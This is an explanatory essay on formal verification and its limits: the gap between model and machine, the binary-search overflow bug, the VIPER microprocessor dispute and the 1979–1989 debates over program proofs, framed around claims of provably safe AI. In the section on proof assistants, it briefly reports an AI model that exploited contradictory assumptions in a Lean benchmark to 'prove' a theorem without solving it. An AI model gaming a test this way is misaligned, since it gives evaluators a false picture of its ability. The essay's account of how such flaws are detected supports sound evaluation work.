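# What past controversies over verified computer systems teach about claims of provably safe AI

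## What does it mean to say that a computer system has been formally verified?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a machine checking every step, to show that a model of a computer system satisfies a written specification. Engineers have applied it to processor chips, compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine code), cryptographic libraries and the cores of operating systems. Since the 1980s developers have announced a number of such products as proved correct. Critics contested some of these announcements, including the one for VIPER, a British microprocessor, and much of the argument was about what exactly had been proved. Some researchers now propose to prove that advanced AI systems are safe, which raises the same question.

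### From intention to artifact

A verification project starts from something people want, for instance that a search through a sorted list should find an entry whenever the entry is there. The verifiers turn this wish into a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. In this example, given a list in ascending order and a key, the system must return a position that holds the key or report that no position does. Next, the verifiers need a model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, because a proof can only be about mathematical objects and a physical chip is not one. The proof is an argument that every behaviour the model allows satisfies the specification. A checker, either a person or a program, goes through its steps. Customers use the deployed artifact, which is the chip or the executable program.

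The proof covers only the relation between the specification and the model. People have to judge whether the specification captures the intention, since nobody has a mathematical description of the intention to compare it with. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small central program of an operating system), warn that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Checking whether the model matches the artifact takes engineering and observation.

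With software the modelling step is easy to overlook, because source code already looks like mathematics. In *Software is Infrastructure*, Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) wrote the same textbook definition of the factorial function in two programming languages, Haskell and OCaml, and ran both versions to compute the factorial of 30. Haskell returned the right answer, 265,252,859,812,191,058,636,308,480,000,000. OCaml returned 458,793,068,007,522,304, because its ordinary integers have a fixed size and wrap round when a result grows too large. A proof that this definition computes factorials is therefore correct for Haskell's integers but not for OCaml's.

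*SoK* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) surveyed verification work on zero-knowledge systems, cryptographic software that certifies that a computation ran correctly, and found four ways to produce a model of a system. A tool can extract the model from the running code, or a compiler can translate the code into a form that suits proof; in both cases people have to trust the tool. A person or an AI agent can write the model by hand, and must then show separately that it matches the code. Or engineers can write the system inside the proof software from the start, which removes the gap between model and code but means rewriting whatever existed before. For hand-written models, the evidence of a match is usually testing, so a project with a flawless proof can still depend on ordinary tests for this step. The developers of one such model compared its tables with the real code on every input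 where a table had at most 65,536 entries, and on random inputs where it had more.

Developers can also extend the proof closer to the machine code that runs. For seL4 they proved that the C source code behaves as the specification requires and then, for some configurations, that the binary code behaves as the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must still be trusted: about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code in the ARM version, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware to work as the model predicts, and attached devices not to overwrite the kernel's memory. The developers are not embarrassed by this list, and reasonably so, since it lets a skeptical reader concentrate on a few identifiable places instead of many thousands of lines. Many projects stop before the binary code. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account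 of security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved, the proofs cover the source code, while an unverified compiler produces the machine code.

### Testing, proof and the midpoint of a binary search

A test runs the system on chosen inputs and gives evidence about those inputs. Testing every possible input is rarely feasible. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests a second. A single proof covers every input that the model of the system allows. But it doesn't check behavior on the real processor, with its real arithmetic, as even the crudest test does. Model checking, a widely used verification technique, lies somewhere between the two. Meyer (2020) notes in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* that it amounts to exhaustive testing of a simplified version of the program, so a bug it finds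 may exist only in the simplified version.

Binary search shows how a proof about a program can fail to match what the machine does. The method finds a key in a sorted array by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the key, and repeating. About 31 looks are enough for two billion entries. Jon Bentley, a computer scientist, used it in *Programming pearls*, a magazine column and later a book, to teach programmers how to argue that their code is correct. The program keeps two positions, *low* and *high*, and the argument is that if the key is in the array, it always lies between them.

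Each round computes the midpoint, *mid* = (*low* + *high*) / 2, rounded down. As long as *low* ≤ *high*,

2 × *low* ≤ *low* + *high* ≤ 2 × *high*,

and so *low* ≤ *mid* ≤ *high*, which means the program looks inside the range that remains. If the entry at *mid* is smaller than the key, then so is every entry before it, because the array is sorted; moving *low* to *mid* + 1 therefore cannot lose the key. The same reasoning, mirrored, covers an entry that is too large. Every round removes at least one position, so the search must end, either at the key or with an empty range, and an empty range means that the key is absent.

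This works for mathematical integers, but a 32-bit signed integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If *low* is 1,400,000,000 and *high* is 1,600,000,000, their sum is 3,000,000,000, which does not fit, so the machine subtracts 2^32 and stores −1,294,967,296. Half of that is −647,483,648. No array has an entry at a negative position, so a Java program stops with an error, while in C the consequences are unpredictable. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reported the fault after it broke a user's program. Bloch had used the same formula in the version he wrote for the standard Java library, and the bug had been there for about nine years. It appears only in arrays of roughly a billion entries or more, a size that Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s.

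The inequality is the step that fails, because it holds for integers but not for 32-bit addition. Every inference in the argument is valid for ideal integers, and a mechanical checker would also have accepted it under that model. The fault is in the model. If it had included 32-bit addition, the proof would have failed at this line, before anyone ran the program. The usual repair computes *low* + (*high* − *low*) / 2, which in the example is 1,400,000,000 + 100,000,000 and never exceeds *high*. Bloch's first repair for C also had a modelling problem. It relied on the result of an overflowing signed addition, which, as a reader pointed out, the C standard leaves undefined.

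Bloch concluded that it is "not sufficient merely to prove a program correct" and that one must test it as well. That is sound advice, but testing had also missed this bug for years. Bentley had tested the program, and years of use of the Java version amounted to a very large test. Neither the tests nor the proof covered arrays large enough to overflow the computer's integer arithmetic.

*ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) examines how often such a mismatch matters in programs for industrial controllers. Existing open-source verifiers treated the numbers in these programs as unlimited, but small Arduino boards compute with 16 bits, so multiplying a reading by 100 overflows once the reading exceeds 327. When the researchers switched the verifier to 16-bit arithmetic and changed nothing else, it raised alarms on 54 of 123 real programs. All 54 were false because they depended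 on sensor readings that the hardware cannot produce, and they disappeared once the model included the sensors' true range. Genuine overflows turned up only in programs that the researchers had built for the purpose. The mismatch can hide real overflows, but these were rare in that sample, and checking for them accurately required a better model of the sensors as well as of the processor.

### What a proof assistant checks

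Bentley's argument fits on a page, and a careful reader can check it. Proofs about whole systems are far too long to check that way, so people write them in a proof assistant, a program that checks the proofs it is given. The best known are HOL, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. People or AI systems have to supply the proofs because, as Bernardi and colleagues recall, results going back to Church and Turing show that no tool can automatically decide every interesting property of every program.

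Inside a proof assistant, a small part called the kernel accepts or rejects each step of a proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, explains that the software that searches for proofs can be as complex as its developers like, and that bugs in it do little harm, because the kernel must still check whatever it finds. Keeping the kernel small makes it easier to examine whether the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. It also lets outsiders write a second kernel and check the same proofs with it.

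The kernel checks the proof of a formal statement. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, stresses that Lean cannot establish whether this is the statement its author intended. Two features of the statement and its background deserve particular suspicion.

One is the axiom, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof and on which theorems may depend. *Axioms*, in the Lean Language Reference, shows that a single line declaring falsehood to be true is enough to prove that 2 = 5, and the kernel is working correctly when it accepts that proof. Axioms also have legitimate uses, and Lean's logic includes three standard ones. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that come in through other theorems. The reader still has to decide whether each listed axiom is true.

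The other is the vacuous theorem, whose assumptions cannot all be true, so it tells us nothing about any real case. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives an accidental example from a collection of competition problems in Lean. The original problem concerned an infinite repeating word with a given shortest period. The Lean version assumed that the word did not have a period of zero, but every word matches itself when shifted by zero places, so no word could meet the assumption. An AI model found the contradiction and used it to "prove" the theorem without solving the original problem. The collection's maintainers have since corrected the error. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a way to catch many such cases, which is to replace the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary unknown statement and run the proof again. If the proof still works, it did not depend on the conclusion, most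 likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

### Four points of failure

A system announced as verified can therefore disappoint its users if its specification is wrong, the model does not match the actual system, the proof covers less than was claimed, or the proof checker accepts a bad proof.

If the specification is wrong, a verified system can meet it exactly and still not do what people wanted. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A proof checker cannot detect this mistake, so people have to review the specification, with tests to help them. The seL4 developers run tests on code they have already proved correct, partly to find out whether the specification describes what they meant.

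In the binary search case, the model did not match the artifact. A mismatch can also occur when a compiler changes a program's meaning or when hardware does not behave as its manual describes.

A proof can be correct even when the claim made about it is too broad. Kolozyan and colleagues describe a proof about ZKsync Era, a system for processing Ethereum transactions in bulk, whose verifier is supposed to reject false certificates. The proof shows that the verifier matches its specification, but nobody had proved that a verifier matching that specification rejects false certificates. Coverage can also be narrow by design. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses OSS-Verify, a method that takes its specification from a fuzz harness, a short program that feeds generated inputs to a software library in search of crashes. The resulting proof covers only the calls that the harness makes to the library, and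 another program may make different ones. In the extreme case, a vacuous theorem covers nothing. Whether a failure counts as an overly broad claim or a faulty model depends partly on the conditions written into the theorem. If Bentley had restricted the theorem to arrays of fewer than a billion entries, it would have been true of 32-bit machines, and the fault would have lain with anyone who repeated the result without the restriction.

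Researchers have found faults in real proof assistants that let them accept bad proofs, which is the failure outsiders tend to think of first. The seL4 developers, however, consider their assumptions about hardware and unverified code much more likely to cause problems than the proof.

Two more terms help locate a fault. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a verification claim to hold but is not itself proved. For OSS-Verify it includes the harness, the theorem statements, the Rocq checker, the compiler used to build that checker, the operating system and the hardware. Kolozyan and colleagues observe that projects more easily under-report the tools they rely on than the gap between model and code. The verification boundary is a narrower term, which Kobeissi (2026) defines in *Verification Theatre* as the interface between code with machine-checked proofs and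 code that people trust without them. A single product usually has code on both sides, and the unproved code has the same kinds of bugs as other software. *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, from Cryspen, a company that sells verified cryptography, reports repeated bugs in platform stubs, interface code and the wrappers through which other programs call the library.

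## What had been proved about the VIPER chip when it was sold as proved correct?

VIPER went on sale around the beginning of 1988, sold as a microprocessor whose circuit design had been mathematically proved correct. At that time, one machine-checked proof about the chip was complete, and it connected two abstract descriptions of the processor, neither of which described a circuit. Nobody had found a design fault in the chips by 1991, when the dispute reached Parliament and the High Court, so the dispute was about the sales claim going further than the proof.

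### A processor simple enough to prove

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a UK Ministry of Defence laboratory at Malvern, designed VIPER because the ministry feared that computer errors had already killed people and would kill more. The designers were John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott. They reasoned, as Kershaw (1987) explained in *The VIPER Microprocessor*, that human error causes most accidents and that computers could prevent many of them if people could trust a computer with an aircraft or a reactor. They did not trust existing microprocessors with such work because the chips were too complicated for anyone to specify completely, manufacturers might change the designs later, and the chips tended to keep running after program errors such as arithmetic overflow.

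The team responded by leaving things out. VIPER worked on 32-bit words, had only a few registers (the small stores inside a processor), and needed fewer logic gates than the Z80, an 8-bit processor of the 1970s. It had no floating-point arithmetic and no interrupts, the signals that outside devices use to break into a running program. It also stopped when something went wrong. In the faulty binary search, the sum overflows and the computer continues with a negative number, whereas VIPER's ordinary addition instruction would have halted the processor and raised an error signal so that a back-up could take over.

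The team also prepared for hardware failures, which no proof can prevent. It had the chips made by different processes. In a later version, VIPER 1A, two processors could run as a pair, with one checking the other's outputs.

### What the developers and sellers claimed

In May 1987, Cullyer and Pygott wrote in *Application of formal methods to the VIPER microprocessor* that they had used formal methods to "prove that the gate-level realisations conform to a top-level specification". A gate-level description lists the chip's logic gates and their wiring. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they made clear in the paper that part of the proof was still unfinished. Kershaw was less guarded in November 1987, writing that formal algebraic techniques "have shown that the design implies the top-level specification". In the same passage, he noted that mathematical proof has no meaning for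 a physical object, which can wear out.

The sales literature did not make such distinctions. Charter Technologies, a small English firm that sold VIPER's software tools under licence, issued a brochure in December 1987 that offered "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". The same sentence appeared on the registration form for a VIPER symposium held in September 1988 at RSRE, the ministry's own laboratory. An article in a VIPER newsletter made the more technical claim that the gate-level design "has been proven to conform" to the specification. Avra Cohn, who carried out the machine-checked proofs at the University of Cambridge, quoted both in a 1989 essay, *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, and wrote that one could call the newsletter's claim false, depending on what "proven" meant. Journalists went further, reporting that mathematicians had shown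 the chip to be free of design faults.

Several organisations committed themselves to the chip. Charter bought a licence to develop and sell the tools and a prototyping system. Ferranti and Marconi, two large British electronics firms, agreed to make prototype chips. Teknis, an Australian company, chose VIPER for a railway signal and crossing control project worth 12 million Australian dollars, according to a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990) forwarded to other HOL users in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, shows that in April 1988 a defence minister expected critical military equipment to contain VIPER from the early 1990s.

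### Four descriptions of one processor

Proving directly that the gates met the specification was beyond the methods of the 1980s, even for a chip as small as VIPER. RSRE therefore described the chip at four levels, each more detailed than the last, and planned to prove that each lower level correctly implemented the one above it.

| Level | What it describes | Written in |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | The effect of each instruction on the registers and memory that a programmer can see | LCF-LSM |
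| Major state | The phases of an instruction, such as fetching it or reading from memory | LCF-LSM |
| Block model | The main units of the chip, such as the instruction decoder, and how they connect | ELLA, LCF-LSM, text and drawings |
| Gates | The individual logic gates and their wiring | The manufacturers' design languages, then ELLA |

LCF-LSM is a logical language from Cambridge and the predecessor of the proof assistant HOL. ELLA is a language for describing and simulating hardware, and it has no proof system.

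NASA, which collaborated with British aerospace researchers, commissioned Computational Logic, a verification company in Texas, to review the proofs. Brock and Hunt interviewed the designers and the Cambridge consultants in April 1989, and their *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) examines the links between the levels one at a time.

### The finished proof

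Cullyer had proved by hand, in about three weeks, that the major-state description implements the top level. Cohn repeated the work in HOL and finished by January 1987. *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* (Cohn, 1988) explains that the two descriptions divide time differently. At the top level, an instruction is a single change of machine state. At the major-state level, the processor moves through a graph of phases and completes the instruction when it returns to the starting phase. Cohn proved that on each return the visible registers and the memory hold exactly what the top level specifies. The proof has 24 main cases, one for each possible route through the graph. In one case, a call to a procedure at a fixed address, the processor returns after four steps, and the proof had to show that the four small changes add up to the single top-level change.

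Cohn took about a week to type in the definitions and six months to produce the proof, which ran to more than a million elementary inferences. She found mistakes that the hand proof had missed. In the major-state description, the processor checked the previous instruction for legality instead of the one it had just fetched. It also tested the wrong value of the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. The top-level specification wrongly treated some harmless do-nothing instructions as illegal. Cohn corrected the descriptions and proved the theorem about the corrected versions. Brock and Hunt consider Cullyer's proof invalidated because the description it covered did not match the top level, and they treat it as an argument for checking proofs by machine.

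Brock and Hunt found Cohn's own proof the most satisfying, but it contributed little to the case for the chip. Both descriptions used the same expression for the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), the part of a processor that adds, subtracts and compares. The HOL proof did not depend on what that expression computes, so it would have succeeded even if the shared definition of addition had been wrong. Cohn concluded that nobody could usefully call VIPER verified on this basis alone. She then decided, for technical reasons, to skip the major-state level and connect the top level directly to the block model, so her first proof has no formal connection to the rest of the chain.

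None of the mistakes Cohn found had reached the chips. Brock and Hunt explain that the designers wrote the major-state description for the proof and that the hardware design did not depend on it. This weakened the claim that proof guaranteed the hardware, because a chip could be faulty even if the description was correct. Cohn inferred that the manufacturers had not worked from the specification she was verifying, and warned against a false sense of security, particularly in the control of nuclear reactors.

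### The proof that stopped halfway

The block model is the first level at which addition and subtraction have to be worked out, so a proof at this level would have been much more significant. In her May 1988 report, *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*, Cohn described this proof as "partially completed". She had finished two of its three stages.

Cohn first had to turn the block model into a formal description in HOL. RSRE had supplied definitions of the separate units, but the connections between them existed only in drawings and text, and she worked them out partly by guessing from the names of the wires. In her first attempt she swapped two of those names. The proof software accepted the result, which was a valid description of a slightly different machine. She deduced plausible-looking behaviour from it before noticing the mistake during an unsystematic inspection.

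In the second stage she deduced what the block model does with every type of instruction, and proved that she had left no type out. By then the work had taken more than seven million inferences. She stopped before the last stage, which was to compare these results with the top-level specification. The comparison needed a theory of operations on strings of bits, which HOL lacked, and some parts might have required detailed knowledge of the design. She also thought the remaining work was of too little research interest to justify doing it.

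Addition shows what was missing. At the top level, the specification extends each 32-bit word to 33 bits by copying its leftmost bit, adds the two, obtains a 34-bit sum and keeps the last 32 bits. The block model adds the 32-bit words as they are, obtains a 33-bit sum and keeps the last 32 bits. Call the two words *r* and *m*, read as whole numbers from 0 to 2^32 − 1. Copying the leftmost bit adds 2^32 to a word if that bit is 1, and adds nothing if it is 0. The two sums before truncation are therefore

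top level: *r* + *m* + *k* × 2^32, where *k* is 0, 1 or 2

block model: *r* + *m*

Keeping the last 32 bits of a number gives its remainder after division by 2^32, so adding a multiple of 2^32 does not change the result. For example, if *r* is 4,294,967,295 (a word of 32 ones) and *m* is 1, the top-level sum is 8,589,934,592, or twice 2^32, and the block-model sum is 4,294,967,296, or 2^32, so both leave a remainder of 0.

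So the two levels agree on the sum, and Brock and Hunt call this case fairly obvious. But nobody had proved it in HOL, and Cohn gave other cases in which the agreement is much harder to see. She sent all the results to the designers, who read through them and found no obvious errors. She judged some of the arithmetic results, including the additions, subtractions and comparisons, to be "neither obviously correct nor incorrect". She was willing to say that the block model had been analysed and inspected, but objected to calling it verified.

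### Six thousand patterns

RSRE used simulation to check the lowest link, from the block model to the gates. Pygott's method, which he called intelligent exhaustion, feeds the same inputs to the block-level and gate-level versions of a circuit and compares the outputs. If they agree on every possible input pattern, the comparison amounts to a proof that the two versions are equivalent. The method reduces the number of patterns needed by marking some inputs as unknown. For example, exhaustively testing a 32-input gate that outputs 1 only when every input is 1 would ordinarily take 2^32 patterns, more than four billion. With unknowns, it takes 33: one in which all inputs are 1, and 32 in which a single input is 0 and the others are unknown, since one 0 settles the output whatever the others are.

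The method can reject a correct circuit, but Kershaw maintained that it should never accept a wrong one. For example, if an input *a* is unknown, the simulator may report that "*a* or not *a*" is also unknown, although it is always true. The method exposed errors in the manufacturers' first designs that, in Pygott's view, ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed.

All this depends on the patterns covering every case. RSRE used more than 6,000 patterns, generated by a hand-written program, but never proved that they covered every case. Brock and Hunt point out that a simple program can check whether a set of patterns covers all of a circuit's inputs, but that showing the simulations have covered every output and every relevant condition takes more care.

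Arithmetic was also hard to check, because few inputs to an adder can be left unknown. The number of patterns needed to check the carry out of an *n*-bit adder grows roughly as 2^(*n*+2), which is 64 for four bits and about 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore divided the 32-bit ALU into eight four-bit slices and checked the slices. It relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the extra circuitry that passes carries between them, and hence for the ALU as a whole. Cohn assumed a complete, correct 32-bit ALU when analysing the block model.

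There was also no mathematical theory relating the languages used to describe the chip, so no one could prove the translations between them correct. Software translated the manufacturers' gate-level designs into ELLA, and RSRE's staff translated the ELLA block model into LCF-LSM by hand. The higher-level proofs nevertheless used results from ELLA simulations as axioms, which HOL could not check.

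### What no completed proof would have covered

Even if every link in the proof had been finished, it would have covered only what was in the top-level specification, which left out some of the features that made VIPER attractive for safety-critical work. The specification described how one instruction changes the machine's state, with no external inputs and no measure of time. It omitted the operator's ability to reset the chip, the single-step mode, external error signals, and the chip's response when memory or another device fails to reply within 63 clock cycles, which is to stop. Cohn had to assume in her block-model proof that none of these events occurred. A chip that reset incorrectly could therefore have passed every planned proof.

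RSRE's researchers knew about these omissions. Cullyer told Brock and Hunt that when the work began, the team did not feel confident about going beyond the simple technique it had chosen. The two reviewers accepted that the problem was hard, though the designers of FM8502, a processor from the reviewers' own company, had found a way to include resets and slow memory.

A less visible omission concerned signed numbers. According to VIPER's manual, the processor would stop when an addition overflowed. The specification defined the overflow signal by a formula on individual bits, but it never mentioned negative numbers, and nobody had proved that the signal appears exactly when the true sum is too large or too small for 32 bits. Brock and Hunt show that a programmer could not even begin to prove that a VIPER program adds two signed integers correctly or halts, because the specification did not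 define which integer a string of 32 bits stands for. They concluded that nobody could use the formula to reason about arithmetic, not that the formula was wrong.

They concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", and that engineers had verified it in the traditional sense, by extensive simulation and informal checking. They added that RSRE could never have completed a formal verification with its original methods.

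### How the developers answered

In his foreword to the report, Kershaw, the project leader, seems largely to agree with the critics. He acknowledged that the proof was incomplete where it concerned the meaning of computer arithmetic, and granted the philosopher James Fetzer's point that strictly nobody can prove anything about a physical device. He remained confident in the chip because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests of actual devices. He also reported that Pygott had replaced intelligent exhaustion, which had depended "too much on human assiduity for comfort", with a new tool, NODEN. In August 1989 RSRE used NODEN to check the gate-level design of VIPER 1A again and confirmed all of it except the comparators, which had too many inputs. This improved the weakest part of the verification, but it came some 20 months after Charter's brochure. In June 1990 Pygott also reissued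 the specification in HOL's own language, as *Formal Specification of the VIPER Microprocessor in HOL*.

The developers did not hide the state of the work from specialists. The abstract of Cullyer's *Implementing high integrity systems* (1988) describes RSRE's early proofs as informal. But a reader of that year's sales literature would have learned only that a proof existed.

Brock and Hunt criticised the claim that VIPER had been proved correct, but they praised the work. They thought the VIPER team had specified the processor's behaviour more thoroughly than traditional engineering would allow, admired both groups for taking on a formidable task, and expected later projects to overcome the problems. Cohn, whose work RSRE had paid for, had independently reached the same conclusion about the claim, and Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft of Brock and Hunt's report.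 This agreement makes it harder to discount their criticisms on the grounds that their company was developing its own verified processor and, as MacKenzie notes, could be seen as a rival.

Kenneth Carlisle, a defence minister, defended the chip in Parliament on 23 May 1991. He described a "debate among theoreticians" about how far VIPER could be called proved, but said that no one had found an error in the design and that its makers had documented and tested it more rigorously than any other microprocessor on the market. The ministry still considered it the best design available for safety-critical use, though Hansard (1991) records that none of the ministry's own safety-critical systems was using it, three years after the earlier minister's forecast.

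Much of this may well have been true, but it is evidence that VIPER was a good chip, and the sales literature had promised a proof. MacKenzie reports the counter-argument that most of mathematics has never been proved in the fully formal sense, so demanding machine-checked steps distorts the ordinary meaning of "proof". That argument has some force for the sum of two words, where a few lines would persuade any mathematician. It does not help with the comparisons that Cohn could not judge either way, or with the 6,000 patterns, because an exhaustive check that may have left cases out is incomplete by anyone's standard, not just a theoretician's.

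### Charter Technologies against the Ministry of Defence

Cohn's second report went to RSRE in May 1988. Charter said it did not see her findings until the middle of 1989, when it had been selling VIPER products for well over a year. RSRE learned of the NASA review that September, after Digby Dyke, Charter's managing director, met Cullyer at a seminar. Cullyer had by then left RSRE for a university post.

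By July 1990 Teknis, the first civil customer, was threatening to sue. It had worked with VIPER for 18 months before learning of the critical reports, and it wanted assurances from both the ministry and Charter that the technology met their claims. The article that Windley forwarded also quotes a manager at Marconi, which had no commercial orders for the chip. Marconi had asked to discuss what could be guaranteed about VIPER, but the ministry had cancelled the meeting. A ministry spokesman told the magazine that it was "a matter of interpretation of the words used", and that nothing is absolutely fail-safe.

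Charter first sought compensation informally, then approached members of Parliament and the press, and in January 1991 sued the ministry in the High Court. According to MacKenzie, Charter alleged among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation, and the ministry vigorously contested this. The firm's losses probably had other causes too. VIPER was too simple and slow for many uses, and engineers preferred processors whose faults they already knew. Government policy prevented the ministry from requiring its contractors to use the chip. By the time of the lawsuit, one defence project and the Australian railway system had adopted it.

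Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard, and no court ruled on the claim. *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof* (MacKenzie, 2006) cites an electronic message of 5 June 1991 titled "VIPER Lawsuit withdrawn". According to Hansard, a member of Parliament asked the ministry later that month whether it had heard from Charter's liquidators, and it had not.

In 1987, more than three years before Charter sued, MacKenzie and two colleagues, Peláez and Fleck, predicted that if customers demanded proofs about computers, a court would eventually have to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. MacKenzie thought the VIPER case came close to confirming this, since judges would have had to decide whether the work on VIPER amounted to a proof. But they might have ruled on narrower grounds. Charter's brochure promised a proof about the chip, and Cohn's reports showed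 that an essential part of the argument had never been completed. A court could have established that without deciding how formal a proof has to be. It would still have had to settle who was responsible for the wording, because the brochure was Charter's own.

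## Can a mathematical proof say anything about a physical machine?

Nobody can prove mathematically that a physical machine will work, but a proof about a model of the machine, together with evidence that the model matches the machine, can justify a good deal of confidence. Computer scientists and philosophers reached this position through a debate that ran from 1979 to about 1990, mostly in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The debate began with the complaint that nobody would ever read proofs about programs. In 1988 a philosopher added that such proofs could not apply to running programs, whether or not anyone read them.

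### Proofs that nobody would read

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. In their account, writing down a proof is only a step towards belief. The author explains it to colleagues and, if they find it interesting, submits it to a journal, where referees read it. Other mathematicians then restate it in their own terms, generalise it and build on it, and errors come to light along the way. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

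They argue against verification on the grounds that a proof raises confidence only after a community has put it through this process, and that proofs about programs will never go through it. They consider such proofs long, shallow and dull, and of no use to someone working on a different program. They conclude that people must believe these proofs "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

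De Millo and colleagues also raised objections that do not depend on whether people read the proofs. They argued that a customer's requirement is informal and a program is formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step that no proof covers. Real specifications are also enormous. The French national railway's payroll had more than 3,000 rates of pay. They denied that many small proofs about the parts of a large system could add up to a proof about the whole, since by one estimate more than half the code in such systems is user interfaces and error messages. And they feared that designers who believed a program could not fail would remove its protections. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, had already left out special provisions for run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified.

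The paper seems to have damaged the field of program verification. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), it led to funding cuts and discouraged students from entering the field. It still divides opinion. When an editor wanted to reprint it in a collection of classic papers, a colleague of the editor objected that it was "a polemical overreach", a phrase Lipton (2019) used as the title of his account of the episode.

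### What machine checking can replace

W. D. Maurer, a computer scientist at George Washington University, wrote the longest of the replies that the magazine printed as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). He pointed out that programmers trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces, and he hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way.

Maurer also denied that program proofs interest nobody, and told a story to show it. A colleague could not work out why a certain sorting program always stops. The program compares two neighbouring numbers in a list of 100. If they are in the right order, it moves forward one place; if not, it swaps them and moves back one place, except at the start of the list, where it moves forward. Because the position *I* wanders in both directions, the program might conceivably run for ever. Maurer was a mile down the motorway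 when he saw the answer, and he rushed back to tell his colleague. The answer was to count all the pairs in the list that are in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. Call this number *U*, and consider the quantity

2*U* − *I* + 99.

If the program makes no swap, *U* stays the same and *I* rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 1. If it swaps and moves back, *U* and *I* both fall by 1, so the quantity again falls by 1. If it swaps at the start of the list, *U* falls by 1 and *I* rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 3. The quantity can't be negative while the program is running, because *I* is then at most 99. A list of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, so the quantity starts at 9,998 or less, and the program must stop within 10,000 rounds.

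De Millo and colleagues answered that the story supported their side. They argued that Maurer could mull over the program because it was short and interesting. They doubted he would do the same for a report-writing program in a company's accounting software, which they had seen and found "very boring".

De Millo and colleagues were probably right that these proofs are boring to read, but their conclusion depends on the premise that a proof can raise confidence only if people read it. Checking that each step follows is only part of what a reader does, and a machine can do that part. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, noted in a draft reply to the critics, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), that people in the field had expected from the start that these proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand. A verifier is a single program, so people can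 examine it at length. Vardi, in *Program Verification*, grants that De Millo and colleagues were right about the need for a social process, but argues that with a proof assistant such as Isabelle the process can be confined to the small logical core. Confining it this way works only if the core is trustworthy.

A proof checker does not check whether the definitions make sense or whether the theorem matters, so people still have to read the theorem and the specification. HOL accepted the first VIPER proof, and people later pointed out that the proof would have succeeded even with a wrong definition of addition. The theorem and specification are usually much shorter than the proof, though De Millo and colleagues had a point when they said that the specification of a real system can be about as long as the system itself.

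Some of their predictions have failed. They wrote that a verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for a real program of any size, and seL4 is a counterexample. Their picture of a programmer waiting for that one word was also misleading. In *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* (2025), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, criticizes the common belief that people verifying a program know nothing until they finish and everything afterwards. The work on VIPER supports him, since Avra Cohn found errors in the chip's descriptions although nobody ever completed the proof.

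De Millo and colleagues' point about cost has held up better. In 1979 Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, and admitted that this was not cost-effective. Vardi treats how much to verify as a business decision, which may favour a major effort for the core of an operating system and none for a dating app. De Millo and colleagues also asked for objective evidence that verification finds errors as well as ordinary testing does, and said they had seen only testimonials from verifiers. This was a fair request, and arguments about the nature of proof could not meet it.

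Leslie Lamport, another of the correspondents, later objected in a note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that the paper had presented a choice between sensible engineering without any verification and a view of verification that only its most naive proponents held, though he conceded that there had been quite a few such proponents.

### Fetzer and the ten computer scientists

James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, thought that verification would fail even if every proof were perfect. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which have physical effects when a computer runs them. His argument runs as follows:

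1. Deductive proof gives certainty only about abstract objects.
2. A running program is a physical process, and people can learn how physical processes behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.
3. So no proof can guarantee how a running program will behave.

The conclusion follows, and both premises are hard to deny. But to make it a criticism of verification, Fetzer needed to show that verifiers were trying to provide such a guarantee.

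*Editorial Process Verification* (1989), a letter to the magazine from ten computer scientists including David Gries, Nancy Leveson and Peter Neumann, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and rebuked the editors for printing it. They wrote that Fetzer had attacked a straw man and had cited nobody who promised absolute certainty about programs running on hardware. They also accused him of factual errors, such as the statement that verification cannot deal with assembly language, and argued that his reasoning would also condemn most of theoretical computer science.

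Fetzer replied in kind, calling them "The Gang of Ten". He conceded that his sentence about assembly language might be literally false, but denied having concluded that verification was useless. He argued that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance, and he named C. A. R. Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two of the field's most eminent people, as sources of that belief.

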